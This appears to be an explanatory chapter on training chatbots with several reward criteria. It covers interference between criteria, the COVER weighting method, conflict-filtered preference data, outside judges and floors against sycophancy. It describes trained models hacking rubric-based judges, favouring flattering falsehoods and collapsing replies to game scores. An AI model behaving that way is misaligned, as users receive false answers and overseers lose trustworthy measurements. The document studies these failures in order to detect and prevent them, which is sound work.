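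Some of this drop is noise, because the test set was only a fifth of MATH-500, or 100 problems, and the highest of many noisy measurements is usually above the true accuracy. Lu and Jiang's control run, which trained the same model on accuracy alone, gives an idea of the size of this effect. Its accuracy fell 5.9 points from its peak and finished at 53.5%, compared with a fall of 14.1 points for the weighted sum, so most of the loss came from rewarding the other two qualities.

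The brevity score probably made the problem worse. Its target is the average length so far, which falls as replies get shorter, so the model can always earn more by shortening them a little further. With a fixed limit, replies that already met it would earn nothing extra for being shorter.

### Why a recipe may not carry over to another model

The same training gave a very different result on Qwen3-1.7B, where seven of the nine methods improved all three scores. Only the plain weighted sum reduced accuracy in favor of the other criteria, and one other method again failed to learn.

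Model size doesn't explain the difference. Among larger models, accuracy fell from 67% to 51% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 51% on Ministral-8B, but rose from 31% to 80% on Qwen3-8B. Lu and Jiang didn't find strong conflict between the criteria's gradients, so a team that checked only for opposing gradients could have missed the drops in accuracy.

One theoretical explanation for why models differ is that training can stall near solutions that favour the easy criteria, for example when the model gives very little probability to the best reply. But the quantities in the theorem behind this explanation take too much computation to calculate for real language models, so a designer can't use it to predict which models will have trouble.

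A team developing its reward on Qwen3-1.7B could have used any of seven methods and seen every score improve, then lost accuracy after switching to Qwen2.5. Reward weights that worked on one starting model are at best a first guess for the next, so the team has to repeat the checks whenever it changes the starting model, even to another size in the same family.

### COVER

Lu and Jiang's remedy, COVER, adjusts the weights during training. For each prompt, it calculates the covariance between a criterion's scores and the replies' advantages, then keeps a running average $\bar{c}_m$ over recent batches. If that average is below a target $c_m^*$, the criterion's weight grows:

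$$w_m \leftarrow w_m\, e^{\,\eta_w \max(0,\; c_m^* - \bar{c}_m)}$$

Here $\eta_w$ sets how fast the weights change. A weight never decreases, although its share of the total weight can. The target is normally positive, so that the weight starts to rise before the covariance turns negative.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH-500, averaged over three runs.

| Target for accuracy | Accuracy's final share of the weight | Final accuracy | Drop from peak | Brevity |
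|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (weighted sum) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 |

The highest target reduced the drop from peak accuracy by about a third, from 0.149 to 0.101, and raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435. The model still lost about a fifth of its peak accuracy, and brevity declined. Part of the gain may be luck, since each setting had only three runs and this target was the best of six, though the trend across targets is fairly steady.

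It is also unclear how much the covariance contributed. At targets of 0.20 and above, the running average never reached the target, so COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step. This is close to a fixed schedule of increases, which a designer could set without measuring covariance. Lu and Jiang compared COVER with fixed weights only on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The model trained with COVER followed more instructions than a model trained with COVER's average weights held fixed (71.4% against 67.6%), but scored lower on helpfulness.

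COVER's other results are mixed:

- In programming, it reduced the fall in the share of programs passing their tests from 14.1 points to 9.0.
- In summarisation, it failed. Summaries collapsed from 44 tokens to about 4 and lost most of their content. The score for covering the reference summary's content lost nearly half its value within ten steps, before the weight had moved much.
- On Qwen2.5-7B, the target of 0.40 that had worked best on the small model did worse than the plain weighted sum over the first 210 steps. Only a target of 0.10 helped reliably.
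- Under GRPO, COVER did about as well as the weighted sum on all three models tested, so it didn't prevent interference on the two Qwen2.5 models.

That last result matters most to chatbot designers who use GRPO. Trying COVER takes few resources, but designers should not rely on it to protect accuracy.

### Why covariance is a poor alarm

Negative covariance is not a reliable warning that a criterion will decline. It was a warning sign on IFEval, where helpfulness, which Lu and Jiang measured crudely as length up to 150 words, had a negative covariance on 42% of training prompts and declined slightly. But on MATH-500, accuracy fell by 14 points even though it had a negative covariance on fewer than 1% of prompts.

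Late in training, nearly every reply earned the clarity point, so only accuracy and brevity still varied. With equal weights, a correct reply then gets at least 2 points out of 3 and a wrong one at most 2. Under those conditions, the average score of correct replies can't fall below the overall average, so the warning was very unlikely to appear.

Lu and Jiang say the mismatch arises because the identity covers only a single small training step. Another likely cause is that the covariance compares replies to one training prompt, while a habit such as skipping steps can spread from easy problems, where it does no harm, to harder ones. Measuring the score itself on prompts outside the training set is a safer way to detect a decline.

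### Training on examples where the criteria agree

A designer can also choose training data in which the criteria conflict less, instead of adjusting the weights. In *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026) keep a pair of replies only if the preferred reply scores higher than the rejected one on every criterion. In Nvidia's HelpSteer2 data, 60% of pairs failed this test when the criteria were helpfulness and harmlessness.

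The researchers started with a Llama 3 model already trained to be harmless and used DPO to make it more helpful. The table shows how often the model gave harmless replies to dangerous requests, and how often GPT-4o judged its replies to ordinary requests more helpful than those of a model without preference training.

| Pairs used in training | Harmless | More helpful |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 90.4% | 35.9% |
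| All original pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Original pairs with conflict | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Original pairs without conflict | 91.0% | 43.4% |
| New pairs without conflict | 84.4% | 71.1% |
| New pairs, plus 10% with mild conflict | 82.1% | 73.0% |
| New pairs, plus 20% with mild conflict | 75.0% | 74.3% |

Filtering the original data protected harmlessness but lost most of the gain in helpfulness. Xu and colleagues therefore had a model write eight more replies to each prompt, scored them all, and picked the agreeing pair with the largest difference in helpfulness. This kept nearly all of the gain in helpfulness and lost only 6 points of harmlessness. Sampling the extra replies made the whole process take about 1.4 times as long.

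Training for both qualities at once raised the average of the two measures by 23.07 points over the original data, mostly because harmlessness rose by 40 points, while helpfulness rose by 6. Most of the gain also came from writing new replies. A rival method that sampled replies in the same way, but chose the pair with the largest difference in total score whether or not the criteria agreed, gained 18.4 points. Requiring the criteria to agree added the other 4.6, which is useful but much less than the full 23.

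The filter has a serious drawback when the reward includes approval. In the hiking leaflet example, the stiff correction wins on accuracy and the cheerful myth wins on approval, so the filter discards the pair. A model trained only on the remaining pairs might learn to prefer a warm correction to a muddled reply, but it gets no direct training on what to do when accuracy and approval conflict, which is when sycophancy occurs.

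Adding back some conflicting pairs helps only if the right reply is marked as preferred. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the extra pairs came from the helpfulness data, so adding more of them made the model more helpful but less harmless. A chatbot designer could instead keep the conflicting pairs and prefer the more accurate reply whenever the two differ in truth, though Xu and colleagues did not test this. The filter also works only if each criterion is scored independently, because it can miss a conflict when a judge gives a cheerful but false reply extra marks for accuracy.

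### Recording each score during training

None of these remedies is reliable enough to replace checking for declines. The simplest check is to plot each score as well as the total. *SAW* (2026) reports a tool-use run in which correctness levelled off early while the format score kept changing, so later changes in the total were a poor guide to correctness. In a mathematics run by Liu and colleagues, the correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps of GRPO, long after the model had learned to meet the length limit.

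The plots should show separate results for the kinds of prompt where a fault would show up. Accuracy on questions from users who hold a false belief should have its own line, because a drop there can be too small to notice in an average over thousands of ordinary questions. The plots should also include reply length and refusal rate, since a change in either often explains a change in another measure.

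It helps to decide in advance what counts as a decline, and Lu and Jiang's definition is a reasonable start. They say a criterion suffers interference if its score falls from its peak by more than the usual variation between measurements and by more than 15% of its observed range, while another criterion improves. The team should save the model regularly so it can return to a version from before the decline.

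### Judges that took no part in training

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. Training can raise the score through the bias alone, so a plot of training scores can't show whether the policy has improved or learned to fool the judge. Since nobody can observe true quality directly, the practical substitute is the score from a second, stronger judge.

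Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark the model's replies to a separate set of medical questions. Sonnet costs about 20 times as much per token, which is affordable for occasional checks but not for every training reply. They recorded four things:

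- the outside judge's score
- the gap between the two judges' scores
- the share of criteria that the training judge marked as met and the outside judge rejected
- the training reward on the full rubric

Both judges' scores rose at first. Around step 240, the outside judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the outside score fell 22 points from its peak. Late in training, the reward on the training rubrics averaged 98% for medicine and 95% for science, so the reward showed no sign of a problem.

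Yang and colleagues advise checking whether the two curves diverge and ignoring the size of the gap. One judge may be more lenient, which shifts its whole curve by a constant, but a constant shift can't make one curve fall while the other rises. This reasoning depends on the outside judge's errors staying the same as the policy changes. A few hundred human ratings from early and late in training would test that assumption.

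Their remedy is to leave out a random 30 to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each step, so that the policy can't rely on any one of them. Leaving out 50% raised the outside judge's late-training score by 2 points on medicine and 7 on science, and made the decline smaller but didn't end it. In a reward that includes approval, the accuracy criterion should probably stay in at every step, because the reward would favor flattering falsehoods at any step without it.

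A stronger judge with the same rubric can still miss a decline. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after training using a panel of three outside judges from different companies. Even when a good judge was used in training, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging without it. The judges without a rubric also rated separate qualities on a seven-point scale. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

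The rubrics explain much of this. About 90% of their weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to avoiding errors or other faults. The policy wrote longer replies with more claims, and more of the claims were wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation and haven't shown that changing the rubrics would fix the problem.

The outside check should therefore include questions that the training rubric leaves out. It should score each quality separately and, where possible, test accuracy against known answers or sources.

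Between these more demanding checks, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a simpler one that needs no judge. The policy writes replies with the rubric in its prompt, and a program measures how much less probable those replies are under the same policy without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without having it in the prompt. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. This check can show when to stop training, but it can't show which criterion is declining or detect a fault that the rubric leaves out.

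### Comparing weightings and reading replies

One training run can't show how a different balance of criteria would have changed the results. Han and colleagues at Meta measured what was lost by rewarding user approval by training three versions of a model that differed only in the weight given to approval. A designer can do the same on a smaller scale and plot each version as a point, with accuracy on one axis and approval on the other. The designer can then discard any version that another beats on both. The remaining points form an estimate of the Pareto front, and its slope shows how much accuracy is lost for each gain in approval. With more than two criteria, several such plots are easier to read than one complicated chart.

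A model can be on the Pareto front and still be bad. On IFEval, Lu and Jiang's Tchebycheff run ended with one-token replies and a helpfulness score of zero. It would still be on the front because it had the highest brevity score of all the methods, so no other method beat it on every criterion.

Reading replies catches faults that nobody thought to score. Late in training, Yang and colleagues' ordinary model filled its replies with repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science reply ran to the length limit. A random sample is useful, but faults are easier to find among the replies with the highest total reward and those with high approval but low accuracy. Reviewers should compare these with the old model's replies to the same prompts, without knowing which model wrote each reply. Counting phrases to find those that have become much more common can reveal a habit still too rare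 to stand out in a sample.

### Setting floors and choosing a model

The team should set a minimum for each criterion before anyone sees the approval results, because people who know that users love a model can easily excuse a small loss of accuracy. When OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, it had favourable user metrics and only vague unease from its testers. A written minimum would have given the testers firmer grounds for their concern.

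The minimum score for each criterion should reflect how much harm a decline would do in the product. A common choice is slightly below the current model's score, but the minimum could then drop a little with each release. Basing it on a fixed past model's score avoids this.

In the invented table below, a company compares three candidates with its current chatbot. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the total is their unweighted average.

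| Measure | Floor | Current | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary questions | 81 | 82 | 83 | 84 | 86 |
| Accuracy when the user holds a false belief | 70 | 72 | 58 | 75 | 81 |
| Consistency across rewordings | 86 | 88 | 87 | 90 | 93 |
| Creativity | 48 | 50 | 62 | 54 | 38 |
| User approval | none | 60 | 84 | 66 | 57 |
| Total | none | 70.4 | 74.8 | 73.8 | 71.0 |

Candidate A has the highest total and by far the highest approval. It is slightly more accurate than the current model on ordinary questions, but 14 points less accurate when the user is wrong. This puts it below the minimum accuracy set for those cases, and higher approval cannot offset that. A single accuracy figure covering both kinds of question might have hidden the drop.

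Candidate C is the most accurate and consistent, but it scores 10 points below the creativity floor. It could suit a product that only answers factual questions, for which the company would have set a different floor. In a general chatbot, its stories and suggestions would be noticeably duller.

The company should release B. It meets every minimum score and beats the current model on every measure, including approval. None of the three candidates beats another on every measure, so using a Pareto plot would not have eliminated any of them.

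The decision also depends on how many prompts the company tested. With 400 prompts from users who hold false beliefs, B's score of 75 has a margin of error of about 4 points, so even the low end of the range is just above the floor of 70. With 100 prompts, the margin is about 8 points and the range extends below the floor, so the company should test B on more prompts before releasing it. The added prompts should be new, because a model chosen for doing well on one set will usually do slightly worse on the next. If B then fails, the company should keep the current model and retrain, since lowering the floor would defeat its purpose.

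After release, the same tests should run on a sample of real conversations, with users' stored profiles and the product's system prompt in place.
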